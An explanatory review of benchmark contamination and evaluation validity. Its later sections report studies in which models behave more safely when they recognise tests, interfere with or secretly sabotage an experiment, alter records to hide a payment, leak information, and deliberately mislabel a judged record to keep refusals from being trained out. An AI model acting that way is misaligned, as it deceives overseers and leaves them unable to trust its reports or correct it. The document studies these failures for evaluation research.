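In JudgmentBench, Claude Opus 4.8 judged legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, had written. Similar training may have given both models the same standard for "excellent" legal work. If so, the later model's high score partly measures how similar the two models are.

In the jargon example, the shared source was the hospital that supplied raters for both the training and the test comparisons. A set of prompts or a language model can also be a shared source.

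### What training and testing can share

| Shared source | Typical case | What a high score may show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Test questions, or close copies, occur in the training data | The model has retained what was right for those questions |
| Answer generator | One model writes both the training answers and the test's reference answers | The model favours or imitates that generator's style |
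| Judge model | One model, or a relative of it, labels the training data and grades the test | The model fits that judge's taste |

Contamination usually means that test material, or a close copy of it, has reached the training data. Let f be the share of test items affected, b the model's accuracy on them, and a the accuracy it would have had without the exposure. Contamination then raises the score by f(b − a), so even widespread overlap leaves the score unchanged if exposure doesn't improve accuracy. Matching software can estimate f, but estimating b − a requires a second model trained without the overlapping material or a second test.

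An answer's generator is a common cause of its style and its quality, so a reward model can do well on a test by favouring one generator's style. This could happen in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its four main sections contain 2,985 comparisons, mostly taken from existing tests, and a reward model passes a comparison if it scores the better answer higher. In the 447 mathematics comparisons, a human wrote the correct answer and a language model wrote the faulty one, so a reward model could get all of them right by favouring human writing. In the easiest chat comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the worse one. A reward model whose training data consistently favoured GPT-4's style would have an advantage there.

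*RewardBench 2* tested whether reward models favour answers from related language models by having the reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built from Qwen and Tülu showed the same pattern with answers from models related to them. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain this. The preference was slight, but it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

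### Skywork-Reward and the RewardBench prompts

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench in October 2024. Its training data were about 82,000 comparisons from public data sets. Nearly three quarters came from Magpie, a group of data sets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible question and then answers it. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored five answers to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair.

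RewardBench's maintainers then warned the team that about 5,000 prompts in one of these data sets, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the test. They suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which had generated Magpie Ultra, had been trained on the prompts and was reproducing them. If so, the overlap arose without anybody copying the test into the training data.

The maintainers' matching script searched for runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words (n-grams) that occur in both a training prompt and a test prompt.

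| Preference data | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Removing the suspect Magpie Ultra pairs eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts, but 68% of the affected test prompts still had a match in the data. Liu and colleagues then retrained both of their reward models, which have 8 billion and 27 billion parameters.

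| RewardBench section | 8B, original | 8B, retrained | 27B, original | 27B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Overall | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both overall scores rose. When the team went further and removed every pair with a matching prompt, the results were nearly the same. These differences are small, and the 27B model's drop on Chat Hard is about seven of 456 comparisons. The team also used a small validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, and that alone could have improved the scores.

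Prompt overlap does not necessarily help a reward model, because a test item also contains two answers and a verdict. A Magpie pair with the same prompt as a RewardBench item has different answers, and its label may reflect a different quality. Many Chat Hard items, for example, pair a correct response with a polished response to a slightly different question. Magpie's two answers both came from a model responding to the same prompt, so they probably differ in quality more than in relevance. A reward model that learns which of them ArmoRM preferred learns little about rejecting an answer to the wrong question, and could even learn a preference that the test penalises. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs did contain preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but they did not check this.

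Memorization could also have inflated the overall scores by only about two points, even if it produced a correct answer for all 673 matching prompts. This estimate assumes that those prompts were spread evenly over the 2,985 comparisons and were as hard as the rest.

Later results from a test with new prompts support the same conclusion. On *RewardBench 2*, the original 27B model scored 75.8 and the retrained version 0.2 scored 75.3. If the original had scored well on RewardBench because it remembered the prompts, its score should have dropped more than the retrained model's on the new test, but it dropped slightly less. The retrained model was again better on safety (96.9 against 94.2). It was again 1.5 points worse at rejecting answers to the wrong question, so its lower score on Chat Hard probably wasn't due to forgotten test items.

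The case is therefore good evidence that these particular matches did not inflate Skywork's scores. It doesn't show that contamination is harmless in general, or even that these models were free of it. The 8B reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a smaller model from the same family as the one suspected of training on the test prompts. Any exposure in that earlier training affected the original and retrained versions alike, so comparing them can't reveal it.

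Developers can also fit a model to a test by choosing training data according to the test results. Liu and colleagues filtered their data further and reached 96.8 on RewardBench, but did not release the resulting model. They said it was unclear whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

### TruthfulQA and its reconstruction

Some overlaps affect tests that developers use as evidence of alignment. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and a good score is usually taken as a sign of honesty. UltraFeedback, the preference data set in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first experiment, includes instructions from TruthfulQA, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference Leakage*. Preference 700K includes UltraFeedback, so a developer can acquire TruthfulQA's questions through two data sets that other people built.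 Similarly, the reward model benchmark RMB takes its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so a reward model trained on WildChat may have been trained on those prompts.

Finding a benchmark's questions in a model's training data doesn't show how much they improved its score. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) estimated this effect for TruthfulQA, which had no held-out set, by writing new questions to serve as one. They call such a set a "retro-holdout". If a model does better on the public questions than on equivalent unpublished ones, publication has probably affected its score.

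The method depends on the two sets being equivalent, so the researchers set four tests:

- Three language models whose training data ended before TruthfulQA's release had to find both sets about equally hard. Their accuracy differed by at most 3.3 percentage points.
- A classifier trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
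- People shown two original questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% by guessing.
- The similarities in meaning among the new questions had to follow the same pattern as those among the originals.

The new set passed all four tests, and no language model had helped to write it. The researchers evaluated twenty models, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. People could easily mistake an increase of that size between two versions of a model for progress in truthfulness.

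The check on difficulty is the weakest part of the argument. For two of the three models in that check, the margin of error was about 7 or 8 points, so the check could have missed a difference nearly as large as some of the reported gaps. Those models were also much less capable than the ones under test, and a difference in difficulty might affect only stronger models. Haimes and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the weaker models example questions and allowing them several answers.

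Their result covers only the non-adversarial questions in the "Misconceptions" category. TruthfulQA's designers selected the adversarial questions using a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection. The new questions are reliable only for models whose training data ended before January 2024, when some of the questions appeared online.

Haimes and colleagues attribute the gaps to "evaluation gaming", but the gaps could have arisen in several ways. A developer might have trained on the questions deliberately, collected them by accident from the web, or repeatedly chosen whichever model version did best on them. In an earlier test, Mistral 7B and two OpenAI models had to fill in a masked wrong answer from TruthfulQA. They produced the exact wording 10% to 15% of the time, which suggests that at least some of the text was in their training data. Mistral 7B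 had the highest rate but the smallest gap of the three.

### When the judge also supplied the training data

A model can score well with a particular judge even if no test question appeared in its training data. In what Li and colleagues call preference leakage, one language model writes training answers, a second model (the student) is trained on them, and the first model or a related model grades the student. The student may have picked up the style its teacher prefers.

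Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started with versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training might already have used another model's answers. Each of the three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against one another on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

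Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i in its contest with the student of model j. The preference leakage score simplifies to

½ [ (W(i, i) − W(i, j)) / (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) + (W(j, j) − W(j, i)) / (W(j, j) + W(j, i)) ]

The score is 20% if each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, and zero if the judges agree on the win rates.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
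|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. If all judges favoured their own students to a similar degree, the last row should also show a clear effect. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, so that each scores the other's student about as highly as its own. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent evaluation.

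Li and colleagues varied the relation between the generator and the judge for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to see how the effect depends on it. In the "inheritance" condition, a model first learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training answers for a new student.

| Relation of generator to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
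| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older judges | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Most of the effect remained under inheritance even when the intermediate model answered new prompts, so a check for repeated prompts would not have found the cause. The effect also grew as the teacher's answers made up more of the training data, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

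In another experiment, the judge only labelled training data. The students wrote pairs of answers, the teachers chose between them, and the students learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. The average score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students learned from the teachers' own answers. At least for this pair of teachers, a judge's preferences influenced the student much more through answers the judge wrote than through its choices between the student's answers.

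However, a related judge's preference for its student may be accurate. GPT-4o might write unusually good answers, train a better student with them and then correctly rate that student higher. The preference leakage score can't rule this out because it only compares judges with each other. If one judge gives a student 60% of the wins and the other gives it 40%, the correct figure could be 60%, 40% or something in between. A large score means that at least one judge is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

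Two further experiments address this objection. In the first, another model rewrote the students' answers to remove distinctive style while keeping the content. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so about half of that score seems to depend on presentation. The score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The remainder could reflect real differences in content, and the rewriting may have accidentally altered some content.

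In the other experiment, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers that people had also judged. One answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Li and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it chose the other answer when people preferred the related model's. The difference was 17.8 points. A judge that recognised quality better than the raters might also produce this difference, but only if people consistently underrated the related models. The experiment had no unrelated judge for comparison, so part of the difference may be a general bias that many judge models share, such as a bias towards long answers.

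Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of labelled examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers instead raised the difference slightly, to 18.7 points, which seems inconsistent with the finding that removing style reduced the leakage score.

A judge also does not need to identify its students' answers to favour them. When asked to pick out their own students' answers, the three judges did about as well as guessing or worse. But a small classifier matched answers to the correct one of three students 82.4% of the time. The text contained the teachers' habits, and a judge could respond to these.

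### Access to Arena's prompts

Many prompts on Arena recur, which exposes it to contamination even though its users constantly write new ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 7.3% of a sample of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. A company with one month's prompts therefore has part of the next month's test and a good idea of what the rest will look like.

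Singh and colleagues estimated how much of this material each company had received by April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. Google's models accounted for 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's for 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. Arena showed some models to users much more often than others. Companies that ran their own models also received every prompt sent to those models, while companies relying on outside hosts often had to request a 20% share. Companies could collect still more prompts by testing unreleased versions. Cohere increased its share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three versions instead of one.

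To estimate the value of such data, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

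Singh and colleagues read the gain on Arena-Hard as a sign of overfitting because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't improve. But training on real users' questions could make a model better at answering such questions without teaching it more facts, and that would be a real improvement for those users. A fairer check would use open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have contributed to the gain if the training examples included answers by OpenAI's models, because it would then have been grading a model trained on answers from its own model family.

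LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the experiment did not measure performance on Arena, since Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a judge model and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in various ways, and it could weaken for models trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment shows a large gain on a related test, but it is unknown how much of that gain would carry over to human voters.

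LMArena also disputed the figures on access, stating that open models made up 40.9% of its data. Singh and colleagues' total is close to that, at 38.6%, combining 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones.

They disagreed more seriously about private testing. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and a company that publishes only its best result will benefit from lucky votes. LMArena put the advantage at about 11 rating points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. New votes do correct for luck, but not for the extra prompts a company collects while testing, or for choosing a version because it suits Arena's particular voters.

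### Detecting overlap and writing new tests

Searching for shared n-grams takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it can flag two unrelated programming questions that share a seven-word stock phrase, and it can miss a paraphrase or translation of a test question. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test items that n-gram filters missed. Outsiders can't run the search when a model's training data are secret.

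Keeping a test private prevents its questions from reaching the training data, but Angulo and colleagues describe four other ways a score can rise. The training data may include the documents the questions were written from, as when a private medical test draws on published case reports. A question may ask the model to predict an event that has since happened. The model may have practised the test's format without seeing its questions. An agent may find the answers online during the test. Their review of 41 reports and papers found none that addressed all five problems.

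Some detectors check whether a model is suspiciously confident about test items, instead of searching its training data. These detectors have become less reliable for models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated such models and found that most detectors then did little better than chance, or lost much of their accuracy after further reinforcement learning. A detector's failure to find contamination is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

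*RewardBench 2* uses newly collected prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from unreleased WildChat conversations whose users had agreed to their use. The paper also compares the prompts with twenty common evaluations to ensure no overlap. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench, but contamination need not account for most of that drop. The new test usually requires a reward model to pick the best of four answers. A model that wins 93.8% of two-way comparisons would do so about 83% of the time if the three comparisons per item were independent. The new subjects are also harder.

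The agreement between scores on the two benchmarks is a better sign of contamination, or of tuning to the first benchmark. The scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the *RewardBench 2* team trained. The team suggests that outside developers may have optimised for the first benchmark.

A test with new prompts can still share a judge with the training data. For the factual accuracy section of *RewardBench 2*, GPT-4o labelled answers as accurate or inaccurate, and the developers kept an item only if Anthropic's Claude picked the same best answer. GPT-4o had also labelled the 270,000 comparisons in the Tülu preference data, one of two sets on which the team trained reward models. For each of five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on the Tülu data gave a factual accuracy score 8.5 to 12.9 points higher than training on the other set,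 Skywork. The Tülu data may teach reward models to recognise facts or to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments of what is factual. The check with Claude removed about 30% of the items, which limits GPT-4o's influence but leaves any mistakes that the two models share. Having people check the facts in a sample of the remaining items would help to separate the two explanations.

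## Training that teaches what an evaluation looks like

A model that has practised the same kind of task can still have an advantage on a test with new prompts and an independent judge. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, whereas copying test items is malpractice. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text, or choose between mixtures of text by comparing benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct version, in which a classifier scores documents by their resemblance to benchmark examples and the developer by default keeps only the top-scoring 10% of the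 text.

A model prepared this way may have gained a useful skill, or it may have learned only the format of the test questions. With a safety test, it may have learned what such tests look like and which behaviour scores well on them.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants. They used MMLU and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning in several steps. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention task-related pretraining around then, and fitted

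A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c_e is the point below which models perform at chance, r is chance accuracy and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average accuracy advantage at equal compute.

The researchers then trained every model on the same material before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. They also recreated the gap by training copies of the older models on this material and comparing them with the originals.

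| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after equal task training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further task training for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gaps of about half a point are not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar training.

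Task training is a mediator here (*newer model → more task training → higher score*), and equalising it blocks that path. Whether the newer models deserved their lead depends on what the training taught them. For MMLU, there is good evidence that it was mostly the format. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. In a "cloze" version, the model sees only the question, and its answer is whichever option it rates as the most probable continuation. The newer models' lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8 in this version. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, newer and older models differed by about a point or less, but rewriting the same questions as multiple choice opened gaps of 12.0 and 11.4 points.

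The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because it has no such check. Training on 600,000 problems may well teach an older model some mathematics. The gap would then close even if the newer models had scored higher because they were already better at mathematics.

### Equal preparation and model rankings

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 separately trained models. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

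The researchers left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as scores that failed to improve for more than a fifth of the models. Agreement could be lower on tests where preparation works poorly.

The method also depends on having suitable training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the data set used to prepare it. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model learns from that example, then practises on the test's questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often.

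They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After equal practice the lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on a stronger model's outputs kept some of its advantage. The models practised on the test's own questions, but they did almost as well on questions the researchers had held back, which suggests they had not simply memorised answers. The practice may still have taught the original model some mathematics, not just the format. The 27-point figure also comes from other papers, so differences in test procedure could explain part of the drop.

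Giving every model the same preparation before a test makes sense for measuring capability, such as finding out which model would do best after a company has adapted it, but not for measuring values. A developer who trains every model to behave well in a safety test before running the test will learn which models can imitate good behaviour, and probably all of them can.

### Documents about how evaluations are built

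In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge of test design can raise a model's safety scores. They define evaluation meta-knowledge as knowledge, stored in a model's weights, of the structural traits typical of evaluations. A model could acquire it from scientific articles or social media posts about AI testing without seeing a test item.

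The researchers generated documents about seven such traits: verifiable structure, conflicting goals, ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, inconsistent environments, placeholders and unusual access. They fine-tuned three open models (Nemotron, GLM and Qwen3) to predict this text, about 106 million tokens in total. The controls were models fine-tuned on random web pages and, for Nemotron, a model from earlier research trained on different synthetic documents.

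They then ran six safety benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools. StrongREJECT consists of forbidden requests, here placed inside a jailbreak. Triggers has one version with hypothetical prompts and another with real ones. OR-Bench contains both toxic requests and harmless ones that an overcautious model may refuse. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in situations where it can blackmail somebody or do similar harm. The table shows the percentage of the time each model refused. Higher is better except in the last column.

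| Model and extra training | AgentHarm | StrongREJECT | Triggers, hypothetical | Triggers, real | OR-Bench, toxic | OR-Bench, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, none | 9.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron, evaluation traits | 30.7 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 68.5 | 80.0 | 12.2 |
| Nemotron, other synthetic text | 16.5 | 18.6 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 71.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3, none | 8.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 78.0 | 8.8 |
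| Qwen3, evaluation traits | 22.7 | 33.9 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 78.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3, web pages | 5.1 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 61.0 | 7.0 |
| GLM, none | 50.0 | 95.5 | 63.0 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 26.1 |
| GLM, evaluation traits | 43.4 | 85.8 | 63.0 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 23.0 |
| GLM, web pages | 44.9 | 95.2 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 86.0 | 43.5 |

The documents clearly raised the scores of Nemotron and Qwen3, and the controls did not produce comparable gains. GLM's results were mixed, and it refused less often on AgentHarm and StrongREJECT than before. When the models did not refuse, they generally behaved less harmfully than before. On Agentic Misalignment, the rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8% for Nemotron and from 37.0% to 8.8% for Qwen3. GLM's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but random web pages lowered it to 8.0%, so the content of the documents may not have caused the drop.

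Developers often check for this problem by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Deckenbach and colleagues had a judge model find such remarks, then looked only at responses without them. Nemotron was still safer on five of the six benchmarks, with refusals up 8.9 points on average. Qwen3 was safer on four, with refusals up 9.1 points. The check would have missed most of the effect. These averages are less reliable than the table because the extra training may have changed which responses mention a test. This form of selection could have left different prompts for the two versions of a model.

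### Safer in general or only on tests

Training on the documents could have raised the scores by making the models more cautious everywhere, or by teaching them to recognise tests and behave well in them. The scores would be misleading only in the second case.

The two versions of Triggers give a hint about whether test-like features caused the rise in refusals. If they did, refusals should have risen more on the hypothetical prompts than on the real ones. Nemotron's rose by 8.5 points on the hypothetical prompts and 0.5 on the real ones, which fits. But Qwen3's rose by 15 points on both, and GLM's rose by 5 points on the real prompts and not at all on the hypothetical ones. Even the real prompts are part of a benchmark, so a model might treat them as a test too. Nemotron also refused more harmless requests, which looks like general caution, but Qwen3 and GLM didn't show the same change.

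The documents could plausibly have made the model more cautious in general. A text explaining that evaluators send harmful requests to see whether a model refuses also conveys that refusing is the right response. Random web pages rarely convey this, so using them as the control can't separate the effects of learning about tests from those of learning good conduct. A better control would be documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas that never mention testing.

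The outcome also needs a better measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends pairing a prompt that resembles a test with one that resembles ordinary use, and checking that the two mean the same thing. It also warns that apparent signs that a model recognises evaluations can mostly reflect the benchmark's format. If the documents raised refusals equally for both prompts in such pairs, the models would have become safer in ordinary use too, where users could benefit.

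Evaluation meta-knowledge could be a hidden confounder in comparisons of released models. Newer pretraining data probably contain more writing about AI tests, and developers also keep improving their safety training. Either or both may explain a rise in safety scores from one generation to the next, and nobody outside the developer can compare the same model trained with and without the writing about tests.

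Models can also learn to think about tests without reading about them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a task's story. This reasoning became more common in OpenAI's o3 as it trained on capability tasks, before any safety training.

### Near-copies of the blackmail test

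Anthropic changed the safety training of its Claude models in response to a test, then studied the models in other situations. In the test's best-known scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Anthropic said when it published the test that its researchers had deliberately closed off every ethical way for the model to reach its goal. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in skybrian's *Teaching Claude why*.

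*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on how to produce such a change. The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4, which could not have read about the blackmail scenario because its pretraining ended before the scenario became public. They generated thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only responses in which the model did not take the unethical option. In a second version, they added instructions that made the model reason openly about its ethics, then removed the instructions before training. In a third data set, which was much less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

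| Added training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally well aligned on this test. But the model trained on advice did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near-copies is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general.

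Making the training data unlike the test was not enough by itself. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the misalignment rate was 19%. Anthropic both wrote those principles and designed the assessment, so the training data and the broader test still share a source.

Anthropic trained only two released models on near-copies, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the effect of the data.

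Sonnet 4.5 also appears to have recognised the blackmail scenario as staged. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for finding patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular words. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested, the blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports an earlier Anthropic finding that internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training.

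Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often it would blackmail somebody in reality, because switching off internal patterns can disturb other processing and may not remove every trace of recognition. Anthropic stopped relying on these scenarios for Haiku 4.5. In a passage Willison quotes from that model's safety report, the company withholds the full results because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, and because the suite consisted of variants of only three scenarios.

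### Newly built scenarios

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in new simulated workplaces. In one, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected on ethical grounds to an experiment on another model, but the project leader has told it the decision is final. In another, a founder who is closing a company asks for help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, the model finds evidence that its employer has published a misleading safety result. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model.

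In a fourth experiment, Claude acted as a judge. It read records in which another Claude model had refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons, and had to label whether that model had followed the instruction. The prompt included a warning that a "non-compliant" label, the correct one, would be used to train such refusals out of future models. The table gives the results for the Claude models that Lynch and colleagues tested in the three workplace scenarios.

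| Model | Interfered with the experiment, openly | Altered company records to hide the payment | Leaked confidential information | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74.4% |

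All these models date from after Anthropic changed its training, and they have a perfect record on the original blackmail test. But they evidently don't behave perfectly in every situation where a model can act against its instructions or help somebody do harm. None of them secretly interfered with the experiment, though, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs.

Most of the wrong labels were deliberate. When the prompt said that "compliant" labels would be the ones used against the behaviour, Opus 4.8's error rate on the same records fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Stricter label definitions also reduced errors, to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the Claude judges. In these cases the model misreported a result to protect behaviour it considered ethical. Training in ethical reasoning might encourage such misreporting, but the study did not compare models with and without that training.

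The rates can't measure how much Anthropic's training achieved. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined several of them against Opus 4.5, so high rates partly reflect the search. Twenty runs also leave wide margins of error. A result of 8 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22% to 61%, and 0 in 20 with one as high as 16%. Most importantly, the researchers did not run Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 in the new scenarios, and those older models might have done much worse.

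Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave well. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that the research scenario might be an evaluation, and in seven of those 12 it secretly sabotaged the experiment. It also did so in four of the eight runs without such a remark.

### Withheld tasks and simulated deployment

An evaluator can make narrow preparation less rewarding by not announcing what the test will contain. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer who wants a high score. If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer has no incentive to improve on any others, but drawing tasks at random from a private pool forces the developer to prepare for whatever might come up.

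This advantage wears off as the developer learns which tasks the evaluator tends to use. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss to society after t rounds of k tasks each is at most

4B · kt / (kt + |F|)

where |F| is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest difference in score that any task can show between two models. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 tasks per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller. The evaluator can counteract it by continually adding new kinds of task. Secrecy about the tasks won't help much, though, if a model can recognise tests by their general design.

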